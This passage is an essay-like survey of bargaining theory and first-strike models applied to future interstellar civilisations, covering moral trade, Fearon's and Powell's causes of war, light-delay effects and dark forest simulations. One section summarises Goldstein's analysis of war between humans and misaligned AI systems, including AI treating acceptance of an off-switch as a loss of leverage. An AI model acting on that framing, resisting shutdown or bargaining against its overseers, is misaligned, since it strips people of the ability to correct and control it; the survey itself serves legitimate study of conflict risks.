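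Such bargains can involve behaviour as well as territory. In an example from *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), Paul becomes a vegetarian and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. He cares little about animals and she cares more about them than about poverty, so both think the world is better off.

Tomasik applies the idea to a fight for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. If total victory is worth 100 points to the winner and each side has an even chance of it, each can expect 50 points from fighting. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on, but keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes this would be worth about 60 points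 to each side. The weaker side can also gain in another version, where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. A standard rule for dividing the gains gives the ecologists about 88 points instead of 80, and the welfarists about 34 instead of 20.

Trade offers less when the value each side places on resources grows in proportion to the amount it has. The two sides can still swap if they need different things, for example if one wants planets for their iron and the other wants stars for their energy. They can also look for what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "hybrid good", which satisfies both. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could together create minds that have both. But Tomasik points out that if the most resource-efficient way to satisfy one side is worthless to the other, neither gains from a deal except by avoiding the losses of a fight.

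Similar values can make bargaining harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods. Each could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other, since nobody can worship both gods at once.

How much trade could achieve therefore depends on how common proportional values will be. Tomasik is fairly hopeful, since many egoists might be content with one immortal copy of themselves and a few backups. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with easily satisfied desires would soon satisfy them in a civilisation millions of times richer than ours, then spend the rest on whatever they could never have enough of. That could be charity, but also copies of themselves or a larger collection of galaxy-sized artworks than a rival's, which no trade can give to both rivals. The two views are compatible, because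 the easily satisfied may need so little that almost the whole galaxy is left to groups whose demands have no limit.

A large number of groups might help even then. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* concerns things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty. Suppose each of 1,000 groups values a star spent on itself at 1 and a star spent on a shared cause at 0.01. Acting alone, each group spends its stars on itself. But if every group gives one star to the cause, each gives up 1 and gets 10, and with more groups the gain would be larger. Every group would be tempted to let the others contribute, so the groups would need an agreement that binds them all.

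Tomasik thinks bargaining is easiest before anyone leaves, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine it happening mostly before people have settled much of space. In Tomasik's version, the factions either divide the accessible universe into territories or send out the same agreed mixture of values on every ship. The mixture removes the incentive to race for more than one's share. Renegotiating later would be slow. Tomasik calculates that each round of talks would take 110 million years if delegates met at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster. An early bargain therefore has to last through any later drift in values, and heirs who no longer want what their ancestors bargained for may see no reason to keep the terms.

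### Wars of principle

Dividing territory doesn't resolve a conflict when one group objects to what another does within its own territory. Tomasik, whose main goal is to reduce suffering, worries that future civilisations will run simulations full of minds in pain or spread wild animals to other planets. Someone who thinks such suffering is terrible has as much reason to stop it a thousand light years away as nearby.

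Bargaining can still work if both sides value partial gains. Tomasik suggests that those who object to running programs that suffer could give up some stars if their neighbours switched to programs that do the same work without suffering but use slightly more resources. Such a deal can invite extortion, because it rewards anyone who threatens to start running programs that suffer. It also fails with a group that wants to end the practice everywhere and sees no value in partial success. If ending it throughout the galaxy is worth 100 to that group, ending it in half the galaxy is worth 0, while an even chance of ending it throughout is worth 50. Tomasik may be right that few agents value brains by the square of their size, but all-or-nothing moral demands are easy to find among humans.

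Tomasik cites research on "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods. Offering these people money can make them less willing to compromise, but Tomasik notes that they will sometimes give up one sacred value for another. For example, a group might tolerate a neighbour's simulations if the neighbour agreed to leave the group's holy planet alone.

Ćirković expects wars over beliefs to be rare between stars because sending an army would be enormously expensive, while a missionary could broadcast ideas by radio or send them as self-copying software. He also expects minds to become far better at resisting harmful ideas, much as security software improves after each new computer virus. These two points conflict, because if the people running the simulations can resist every broadcast, persuasion will fail, and anyone determined to stop them will have only trade or force left.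 The cost of an army is the better argument, though it applies much less to digital minds that share a building.

Ćirković remarks that history's worst violence came from imposing uniformity. A population's different way of life gives its neighbours a reason to attack only if they care how others live. The risk of war may therefore depend less on how many different values exist than on how many groups have aims for everyone else, and how strong those groups are.

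Even if distant galaxies reach a bargain over such aims, it is difficult to check that each side is keeping it. The inhabitants of a galaxy who had promised to give up a practice could destroy the inspectors and deny having done so. Tomasik suggests that every galaxy contain members of each faction, strong enough to make the others keep their promises. This would make agreements much easier to monitor, but it would also put groups that cannot tolerate one another close enough to attack.

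## Bargaining theory and why groups that lose by war may still fight

Most of the powers in the galaxy example did better by splitting the stars than by fighting over them, because war would have destroyed some of what they wanted. Wars on Earth are destructive too, and governments know this before they start one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made their decision to fight anyway the central puzzle of bargaining theory, which treats war as a failed negotiation. An explanation of a war must show both that a group could gain by attacking and why its rival didn't offer it as much not to attack.

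The argument that Torres takes from Hobbes doesn't solve the puzzle. Without a common ruler, nobody will stop two settlements from fighting. But as Fearon says of states, that doesn't explain why they would fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war.

### Deals that beat fighting

Suppose two equally strong groups want a prize worth 100, such as the output of a power station, and a war would cost each group 10. Each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war. Both are better off than fighting with any split that gives each between 40 and 60, and these splits are called the bargaining range.

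More generally, if group A would win with probability *p*, and the two groups' costs are *c*_A and *c*_B as shares of the prize, then both would accept a peaceful split that gives A any share from *p* − *c*_A to *p* + *c*_B. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, whatever the odds. For example, if the prize were 100, war cost each side 10, and A had a 90% chance of winning, A would expect 80 from war and its rival would expect nothing, so any split that gave A between 80 and 100 would suit both. A weak group gets worse terms, but weakness alone does not lead to war. Weapons that make war costlier for both sides widen the range.

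Fearon considers three reasons why groups might still fight. They may have private information and a motive to bluff about it, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

### Bluffing about strength and resolve

If two groups dispute something worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, then each expects 60 from war. No split of the 100 can give both that much. With these costs, no split can satisfy both groups once their estimates of winning add up to more than 120%. Fearon argues that fully rational groups with the same information would agree on the odds, so they can disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't.

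A group may also misjudge how costly a war would be for its rival. Suppose B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 40, with equal likelihood, and only B knows which. A, whose own cost is 10, makes one demand that B must accept or fight. B will accept a demand for 60 in either case, but a demand for 90 only if its cost is 40. If A asks for 90, it has an even chance of getting 90 and an even chance of a war worth 40 to A, for an average of 65. That is more than the 60 it could get for certain, so A asks for 90 and runs a 50% risk of war.

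B could try to prevent this by announcing that it isn't afraid to fight, but A would learn nothing, because a frightened B would say the same. Fearon shows that in a model of this kind, announcements that carry no penalty for bluffing change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Baliga and Sjöström found that messages could almost eliminate attacks, but the leaders in their model were caught in a Hobbesian trap, where two peaceful sides both gain from being believed, whereas groups dividing a prize each gain by exaggerating their willingness to fight.

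To be believed, a group has to do something it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as mobilising an army. That can itself make war more likely. Digital minds might escape this problem if they could prove their intentions by letting others inspect their code.

Fearon's main example of disagreement about strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

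Private information explains how wars start better than why they last. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Fearon also admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that their own chances of winning were worse than they had thought, so ordinary misjudgement may matter more than private information.

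Having many neighbours gives a group another reason to fight. A group might give up a moon worth 5 to avoid losing 10 in a war. But if it expects 20 other neighbours to make the same demand once they hear of the concession, it could lose 105 by giving way. Fearon describes states that fight to gain a reputation for resisting such demands, and in a population of thousands of independent groups, more groups would learn how each one responded.

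### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some disputes are over things that can't be divided. For example, a dispute about which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that such disputes explain much about why groups fight, because governments can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

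Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. Groups can always draw lots for a prize they can't divide, as in the coin toss for the galaxy. The problem is that the loser may break its promise to accept the result and fight anyway.

The position of singleton would be the hardest prize for groups in very large future populations to divide. They could share it through votes or a constitution, or toss a coin for it. But whoever controlled the singleton could later rewrite the constitution, and the losers of the coin toss would have to give up their means of resistance along with the prize.

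### Promises that a rising power will break

A commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. The following example illustrates Powell's mechanism with invented numbers. Two groups share resources that yield 100 in each of ten periods. If they go to war, each side loses 10, once, and the winner takes everything from then on. The odds are even now, but from the next period onwards one side, the rising one, would win nine times out of ten.

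If the declining side attacks now, it expects half of 1,000, less the 10 it would lose by fighting, or 490. If it keeps the peace, the rising side can give it at most the first period's 100 now. In the next period, 900 remains, and the declining side could expect only a tenth of that from a war, less 10, or 80. If the rising side sets the terms, it will offer no more than that, so peace is worth at most 180 to the declining side. Even if the declining side set the terms, it would have to leave the rising side the 800 that it could expect by fighting, so peace would be worth 200, still far less than 490.

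Both sides would like a better deal. The rising side also expects 490 from an immediate war, so it would willingly promise its rival 495 and keep 505. After handing over the first 100, it would still owe 395. But it could then expect 800 from fighting, compared with 505 from keeping its word, so its rival would not believe the promise.

The declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither side misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side can have this motive without fearing a future attack.

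Whether a war of this kind happens depends on how fast the odds change. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls by five percentage points each period, from 50% to 10% in eight steps. If the rising side pays its rival 95 in the first period, 85 in the second, 75 in the third and so on, the rival gets as much as it would expect from war. The odds still fall to 10%, but the rising side never has to promise more than it can pay at the time.

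The amount of lasting damage also matters. A one-time loss of 10 units is trivial to a population with a million periods ahead of it, but the permanent loss of a tenth of its resources is not. Powell finds that when groups care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side does better to attack if *Δ*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *Δ* is the sudden shift in the odds and *d* is the share of all resources that war would permanently destroy.

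| Share that war would permanently destroy | Shift in odds above which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 percentage point |
| 10% | About 11 percentage points |
| 25% | About 33 percentage points |
| More than a third | No shift is large enough if the odds start even |

A civilisation that could rebuild completely after a war would therefore have more reason to start one. This counts against Torres's assumption that more powerful weapons make space more dangerous, at least where both sides would suffer the damage. A weapon that let one side win with little damage to itself would make war more likely.

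A rising group can sometimes avert a preventive war by limiting its own growth or handing over some of what makes it strong. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this custom as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. He also thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

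Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that the theory doesn't explain how such a war could end without one side being destroyed. If the declining side merely wins a battle, its rival may start growing again.

### Other promises that groups cannot keep

An advantage to striking first also creates a commitment problem. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. If whoever attacks first has a 55% chance of winning, each side expects 45 from attacking, and the range of splits that both accept narrows to between 45 and 55. If the attacker's chance is above 60%, any split leaves at least one side preferring to attack. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

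Deudney's prediction that offence will dominate the solar system would be very worrying if it meant that striking first gave an advantage. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since European states had lived at peace with the same weapons before 1914. He thinks they more often leave less room for agreement when another problem arises. Offensive weapons could even discourage war if they made total defeat more likely without favouring whoever struck first, because groups that care most about survival would find fighting too risky.

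Groups also fight over things that would make the winner stronger in the next dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Among digital minds, a chip factory could give its owner a similar advantage. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which groups avoid war by trading such assets in small pieces, so that no single concession changes the odds of winning a war by much. Groups could easily divide a thousand computers this way, but would have more trouble dividing the only factory that can make them.

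Powell adds a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Two groups may be able to deter each other forever, but only by spending heavily on defence. Suppose they must permanently spend 12% of their combined output on weapons, while a war would permanently destroy 10%. If both care enough about the distant future, at least one would rather fight, even without any advantage to attacking. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

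Wasteful competition can therefore be a cause of war as well as an alternative to it. The motive to fight is strongest when there are only two groups, since the winner could then disarm. A group with a thousand rivals would still have to guard against the other 999 after defeating one.

### Colonies seen by old light

Distance makes a growing neighbour harder to judge. If a colony 10 light-years from its founders grows by 5% a year, the founders see it as it was 10 years ago, at about 61% of its present size. A strike launched at nearly the speed of light would take about 10 more years to arrive, and by then the colony would be about 2.7 times the size it appeared to be at launch.

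| Distance | Apparent size as a share of present size | Size when a strike arrives, compared with size last seen |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 81% | 1.5 times |
| 10 light-years | 61% | 2.7 times |
| 50 light-years | 9% | 132 times |

A slower weapon makes the difference much larger. At a tenth of the speed of light, a strike on the colony 10 light-years away would arrive 110 years after the colony emitted the light that prompted the attack. By then the colony would have grown more than 200-fold. These figures apply only to young settlements, because growth of 5% a year can't last for many centuries.

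The delay forces anyone considering a preventive war to decide early. Suppose the founders' system has stopped growing and they want a strike to land before the colony overtakes them. Even with a weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light, they must launch while the colony still looks about 38% as large as their system. They also can't wait for an answer to a peace offer, because the offer and the reply would take 20 years, during which the colony would grow 2.7-fold.

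Distance worsens the problem of private information, since each side has only outdated information about the other and more opportunity to hide things. It also makes promises harder to enforce. If the colony broke an arms agreement, the founders wouldn't see it for ten years and their response would take at least ten more to arrive, so the colony would have at least two decades to benefit from cheating. Fear of unknown parties would add to these problems if neither side could be sure it had found all its neighbours.

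On the other hand, a distant prize is worth less to a conqueror. Whole star systems are also easy to divide between groups. Gaining one additional distant star would seldom give a group much military leverage over the others, so the bargaining problem posed by strategic territory mostly disappears. A first strike launched on ten-year-old information may leave survivors who can retaliate, though it may also arrive with almost no warning.

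Distance has a less certain effect on the danger from a rising power. In Powell's model, the colony's growth matters only if it changes who would win a war or how much the colony can extract by threatening one. If neither side can seriously harm the other across 10 light-years, the founders need not fear a worse peace later, however large the colony becomes. But they have much to fear if one strike could destroy a star system, and the communication delay leaves them little time to negotiate.

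### Humans and AI systems

Groups can misunderstand each other even when they live close together. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, that can plan strategically and that are roughly as powerful as humans. The model would not cover much stronger systems, which would have no more need to bargain with humans than humans have to bargain with ants.

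Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. They have never fought one, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Biological weapons might not affect machines. Some human leaders may also assume they would win because they see AI systems as tools that could never resist. Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone wouldn't cause disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, but argues that humans and machines may analyse the same evidence in very different ways.

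Goldstein also worries about power shifts. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build their successors. Some bargains would themselves shift power. AI systems that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and humans would be weaker if they gave AI systems a right to improve themselves.

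A similar argument applies to human governments racing to build the first superintelligence. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk that a state will attack a rival before the rival succeeds.

Goldstein's most distinctive argument concerns how far a war would spread. Both sides may prefer a limited war to a total one, but neither will hold back if it expects the other not to. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

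Schelling argued that enemies can coordinate on restraint without talking by using "focal points", limits so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them. Examples include coastlines and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein thinks these limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. Humans spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Their data centres may also be in human cities, so attacking them could kill many people.

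Human armies usually get weaker the farther they go from home, which helps keep the peace between continents. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent when the two sides live among each other.

Two populations of digital minds would have less trouble finding focal points, because each would have machines and power supplies that the other could threaten. Settlements around different stars would also have an obvious boundary in the empty space between them. The lack of focal points is therefore mainly a problem for different kinds of populations that share a planet.

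Goldstein proposes creating the missing similarities. Humans could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if the city were destroyed. Goldstein also suggests better tests of AI abilities, limits on how quickly those abilities grow, and a place for AI systems in democratic government. In separate work, Peter Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems property and contract rights, which would help both sides gain from trade and so give both more to lose from war.

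Some of these proposals conflict. A limit on AI growth is one of the bargains over power that Goldstein considers hardest to reach. Goldstein also suggests making AI systems so different from each other that they would struggle to organise a revolt, but they would then struggle just as much to agree on a peace treaty and keep it.

### Leaders who do not pay for the war

Fearon treats each group as a single actor that bears all the costs of its wars. He admits that leaders often pass those costs on to soldiers and citizens, and considers this very important in practice, but leaves it out of his model. In the example with a prize of 100, if the leaders on both sides bore none of the cost, the range of 40–60 would shrink to an exact split of 50–50. If they enjoyed war or profited from it, no split would be acceptable to both sides.

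Powell shows how a struggle inside one group can have the same effect. Suppose two states again dispute a prize of 100, with even odds, and a war would destroy 10 of it. Each state as a whole expects 45 from war and would accept any share above that. But one state is run by a faction that takes 80% of the state's wealth while in power and gets 20% if it loses power. The faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace, and a 90% chance if its state wins a war. It would need a share of about 67 to keep the peace, but the other state would concede no more than 55, so the faction chooses war even though most of its people would lose by it.

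The assumption that each side is a single actor could fit some future populations better than it fits states. A settlement made up entirely of copies of one mind might have no factions, at least until the copies began to differ. But a trillion digital minds could belong to a few companies, as many of the experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad thought likely at first. The owners could then start a war in which the minds did the fighting and suffered the losses.

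Even someone who knew exactly the odds of victory and the losses from fighting could not predict which disputes would end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis led to fighting is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Two rival settlements might have reason to bluff and no way to enforce a promise, yet still reach a deal.

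## Models and simulations of first strikes between strangers

Groups can bargain only if each knows the other exists and can understand its offers. Two civilisations that have just detected each other across many light years may share no language and know nothing of each other's past. Some writers think each would then do best to destroy the other immediately. Others have tested that claim with two-player games, simulations and a theorem about undetected parties. Most of this work concerns humans and aliens, so it applies most directly to branches of humanity that have been separated long enough to become strangers.

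### The dark forest argument

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the universe is like a forest at night, full of armed hunters. A hunter who hears someone else can't tell whether they are friendly, and calling out would give away his own position. So he stays silent and shoots anyone he finds. Liu starts from two axioms: survival is a civilisation's primary need, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds that civilisations can't remove their suspicion of each other by communicating, and that a weak one may advance so fast that it becomes a threat before others can check on it.

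*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) models the argument as a game and checks the steps with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Civilisations that put survival first and compete for finite matter, as the argument's two axioms say, could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if someone could enforce a treaty, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they dealt with each other often enough to punish attacks. The dark forest argument therefore also has to assume that none of these four conditions holds.

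Whether they deal with each other often enough depends on patience as well as distance. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round while both hold back, 5 for attacking a neighbour that holds back, and 1 once both are attacking. By Ou's formula, holding back is the better choice if a side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A side that discounts the future by 1% a year meets that condition at distances up to about 35 light years, and one that discounts it by 0.1% a year meets it up to about 350 light years. This result applies only to attacks that the victim survives and can punish.

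Liu's hunters both hide and shoot, but Ou finds a much stronger case for hiding than for shooting, which requires much stronger assumptions. If broadcasting raises a civilisation's chance of being found by one percentage point, and being found raises its chance of destruction by ten points, then broadcasting adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction. It is worthwhile only if contact and the savings from not hiding are together worth more than a thousandth as much as survival.

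### Why striking can be the safer choice

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap because the two sides could not talk. They rely on a theory of language in which words get their meaning from how people use them in context, so someone can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do. A radio signal from another star comes without that context, and a reply may take centuries. They conclude that even knowing where an alien civilisation is would be dangerous. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, says that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis took their game from the Cold War and added that advice to strike first "might be premature".

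An example with invented numbers shows how such a game works. Suppose a strike succeeds 80% of the time, and a side that survives one hits back with the same chance of success. If both sides decide to strike, each is equally likely to land the first blow. One side's chances of survival are then:

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 100% | 20% |
| **It strikes** | 84% | 52% |

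Peace is best for both sides, since both are then certain to survive. But if a side has no idea what the other will do and so treats both choices as equally likely, it has a 60% chance of surviving if it waits and 68% if it strikes. Game theorists call striking the "risk-dominant" choice. Waiting is better only if the other side's chance of striking is below one in three.

If strikes succeeded only 30% of the time, the same side would have an 85% chance of surviving if it waited and a 77% chance if it struck. Under these rules, striking is safer only when it works more than two-thirds of the time. Ou puts the threshold at one half if hardly anyone is hostile from the start. But Ou's formula gives a striker the advantage of the first blow even when both sides strike, and they can't both strike first. Whether any weapon could be that reliable across light years depends on physics.

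Ou also shows that if each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how often strikes succeed, the only equilibrium is for both to make the safer, "risk-dominant" choice, even if both would prefer peace.

Steven Firth's *An Assay on the Hobbesian Trap* blames the trap on a preference for safety over reward. According to Koberlein's *Place Your Bets* (2023), Firth thinks both sides would see how much they could gain from cooperation and choose it. In the example, though, striking gives a better average chance of survival, so even a side with no special dislike of risk would strike. Firth's argument works if the rewards are large enough. If mutual restraint led to an exchange of knowledge worth as much as 30 percentage points of survival, waiting would score 75 on average, against 68 for striking. Liu's first axiom rules out this trade-off by ranking survival above everything else,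 but people routinely accept small risks of death for other benefits, and their descendants might too.

Firth adds that each side could infer a good deal about the other. The other side must have evolved under the same laws of physics, and it could hardly have built advanced technology without cooperation. But cooperation within a group is weak evidence of how it treats outsiders, as shown by the Europeans who cooperated to cross the ocean and then conquered the Americas.

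### How far suspicion spreads

A peaceful civilisation might strike because it fears that its neighbour fears it. Ou shows that this suspicion need not grow until everyone expects an attack. In the example above, waiting is better while the chance of being struck is below a third. If all peaceful civilisations face the same odds and a quarter of all civilisations would strike no matter what, the peaceful ones still do better to wait. Each can work out that the others will wait too, so the suspicion grows no further. If 40% would strike regardless, every peaceful civilisation does better to strike. When civilisations differ in how readily they attack, suspicion can build in stages, as it did among the leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model, and may stop partway.

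The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many civilisations count as threats from the start. Ou combines the chance that a neighbour is already hostile with the chance that it becomes dangerous before anyone can check. If the first is 10% and the second 30%, the total is 37%, enough to make everyone strike. But Ou acknowledges that this calculation assumes every civilisation that becomes able to destroy its neighbour is willing to do so. If most were unwilling, the total could be close to 10% and peace would hold.

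Ou also assumes that messages reveal nothing about the sender's intentions, which rules out the kind of reassurance that could keep the peace in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

### Civilisations that reason about each other

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilisations, placed at random points on a square, that each try to work out what the other will do. Each one's technology grows along an S-shaped curve, and the starting date and speed of growth vary. Better technology lets a civilisation see and strike farther, until it can reach the whole square.

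At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target within reach and fails against a stronger one. A destroyed civilisation loses one point and has to start again from nothing. Hiding makes a civilisation's technology look less advanced than it is. Kuusela and Roy varied the payoff for attacking from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.1, and interpreted a loss mainly as moral reluctance. They called civilisations "selfish" if they neither gained nor lost points by attacking, and "weakly universalist" if they lost 0.1 because they gave some weight to the lives of others.

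The civilisations know each other's location but get only noisy readings of each other's technology. Each keeps a large set of guesses about the situation and gives more weight to those that fit its readings. It then simulates what would follow from these guesses to find the action with the best outcome. A level 1 civilisation assumes its neighbour acts at random. A level 2 civilisation assumes its neighbour is at level 1 and predicts what such a neighbour would believe and do.

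When attacking brought a gain, about half of all actions were attacks. The stronger civilisation attacked at nearly every turn, and the weaker one couldn't reach it. When attacking carried a penalty, attacks were very rare. In Kuusela and Roy's summary, selfish civilisations "always create a war-like universe".

That summary is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the attacks may have been random choices. When attacking carried no penalty or reward, about a quarter of all actions were attacks, and Kuusela and Roy estimate that the stronger civilisation attacked on about half of its turns. It could not plan far enough ahead to see any benefit in attacking, so it may have picked at random between actions it had no reason to rank. If so, even a slight reluctance to kill would prevent most of these attacks.

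Kuusela and Roy then gave the stronger civilisation a real motive to attack, by making it possible that the weaker one would soon overtake it. A selfish civilisation at level 2 attacked every time. A well-meaning civilisation at level 1 attacked more often the more certain it was of being overtaken, because it expected its neighbour to act at random and so perhaps to attack. A well-meaning civilisation at level 2 never attacked if it knew that its neighbour was well-meaning too, because it could work out that such a neighbour would gain nothing by attacking a weaker civilisation.

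In the final experiment both civilisations were well-meaning, but each thought there was a 50% chance that the other was selfish. The stronger one attacked in 14% to 23% of runs when it was most confident of being overtaken, and seldom or never otherwise. The weaker one hid in 31% to 50% of runs, compared with at most 8% when neither had any doubts. The experiment is evidence that doubt can lead well-meaning civilisations to strike first, but the error margins on the attack rates, almost 25 percentage points either way, are too wide to give a good estimate of how often.

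In Kuusela and Roy's model, well-meaning civilisations that knew each other's aims became more peaceful when they thought harder about each other's minds. Kuusela and Roy tested only a 50% chance that the neighbour was selfish, so the effect of a 5% chance is unknown. Their model leaves out light delay and messages, and strikes against a weaker target always succeed. It also has only two civilisations, so no third one can see an attack and respond to it.

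Kwan Hong Tan's *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?* (2026) simulates a bounded galaxy that many civilisations enter and leave. According to Dam, Tan assumes that each attack makes nearby observers more hostile. Tan concludes that a dark forest develops only under some conditions. But Tan's attackers consider only retaliation by their target when they decide whether to strike, so the observers' hostility can make the galaxy more dangerous without deterring anyone.

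### Showing peaceful intentions

If doubt about aims can cause first strikes, a civilisation could make itself safer by proving that it is peaceful. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states which want only security can avoid fighting each other by revealing their motives through steps that an aggressor would lose too much by taking. Suppose that a peaceful state would lose 5 units of value by scrapping its long-range weapons, while an aggressor would lose 20 because it had planned to use them. If being trusted is worth 10 units to either, only the peaceful state will scrap them, so its neighbour can safely conclude that it is peaceful.

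However, the neighbour must be able to see that the weapons are gone. From another star, it might see a large launcher being taken apart but miss a smaller one built in secret. A peaceful civilisation would also be exposed while the news travelled, because the neighbour could launch a strike before learning of the disarmament, and the peaceful civilisation would then have fewer weapons.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) finds that such signals can also do harm. In its model, groups keep their character from one generation to the next, but each generation has only a noisy memory of the last encounter. The older generation can send the younger one a costly message of peace. These messages can prevent unnecessary wars, but once violence has begun they can entrench a stalemate. In the equilibrium Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, peaceful elders send reassurance only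 after something has alarmed them, and even then only sometimes. Settlements around different stars might be in a similar position, because people could die before their messages were answered.

### Witnesses that nobody has detected

An attacker that destroys its target completely may still face others who saw the attack. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, argues that this should deter unprovoked attacks. Korhonen's equation, which Dam reproduces, multiplies the chances that the attacker identifies its targets, hits them, destroys them and escapes a response from civilisations it hasn't detected. Even if each chance is 95%, all four go well only 81% of the time, leaving a 19% chance of punishment. That risk would deter an attacker that already felt fairly safe, but not one that thought waiting was more dangerous.

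Unknown witnesses could make punishment much more likely. If each had an independent 1% chance of punishing an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63% with 100 witnesses and almost 100% with 1,000.

But a witness may prefer to let another witness punish the attacker, especially if doing so would reveal its own position. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) applies this problem, called the volunteer's dilemma, to a newly discovered planet that every civilisation wants destroyed but would rather another destroyed. The same reasoning applies to punishing an attacker. If the burden of punishing the attacker is half as large as the benefit to each witness, the standard solution of the game gives a 75% chance that at least one of two witnesses acts. With ten witnesses the chance is 54%, and it falls towards 50% as the number grows,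 so a thousand witnesses would deter an attacker no better than ten.

Witnesses would have a stronger motive to help if they expected to be attacked next. Dam cites a model by Che, Huang and Lim in which an attacker can defeat two victims one at a time only if the bystander thinks a later attack on itself is unlikely enough. Dam also cites Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who found that where fear of a first strike is the main danger, the promise of outside intervention makes peace easier to sustain even if the intervention comes late.

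Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, use the possibility of unseen civilisations to argue against the Hobbesian trap. If humans found one civilisation nearby, it would probably be one of many, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the only other civilisation were next door. Yet none of them has attacked Earth, so something may be holding them back. If humans and their neighbour both reason this way, each will expect the other not to attack, and neither will need to strike first.

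If many civilisations could have attacked Earth, the fact that none has would suggest that each was very unlikely to do so. With 1,000 such civilisations, each only 1% likely to have attacked by now, Earth would have had about a 0.004% chance of escaping. But they may simply not have found Earth yet, or they may all be hiding from each other, as the dark forest argument predicts. Contact would remove that protection, so Jebari and Asker's conclusion would fail when it was most needed. Jebari and Asker's argument is stronger if civilisations hold back because they fear witnesses, since that fear would remain after contact.

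A civilisation that fears witnesses to an attack also has a reason to leave a newly found neighbour alone instead of befriending it. Dam quotes Chao Yu, who argued in 2015 that more advanced civilisations might see any attack, and that the safest course is therefore to reduce contact with outsiders rather than observe or destroy them.

### When the list of neighbours may be incomplete

Dam, of the University of Utah, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first. Dam chose them by judgement, so the proportions don't describe the whole literature. Ten, including Kuusela and Roy's, assume that the players know exactly who else is in the game, but a civilisation can never be sure that it has found all of its neighbours. Dam calls this an open roster, and asks how much of the case for striking first still holds under it.

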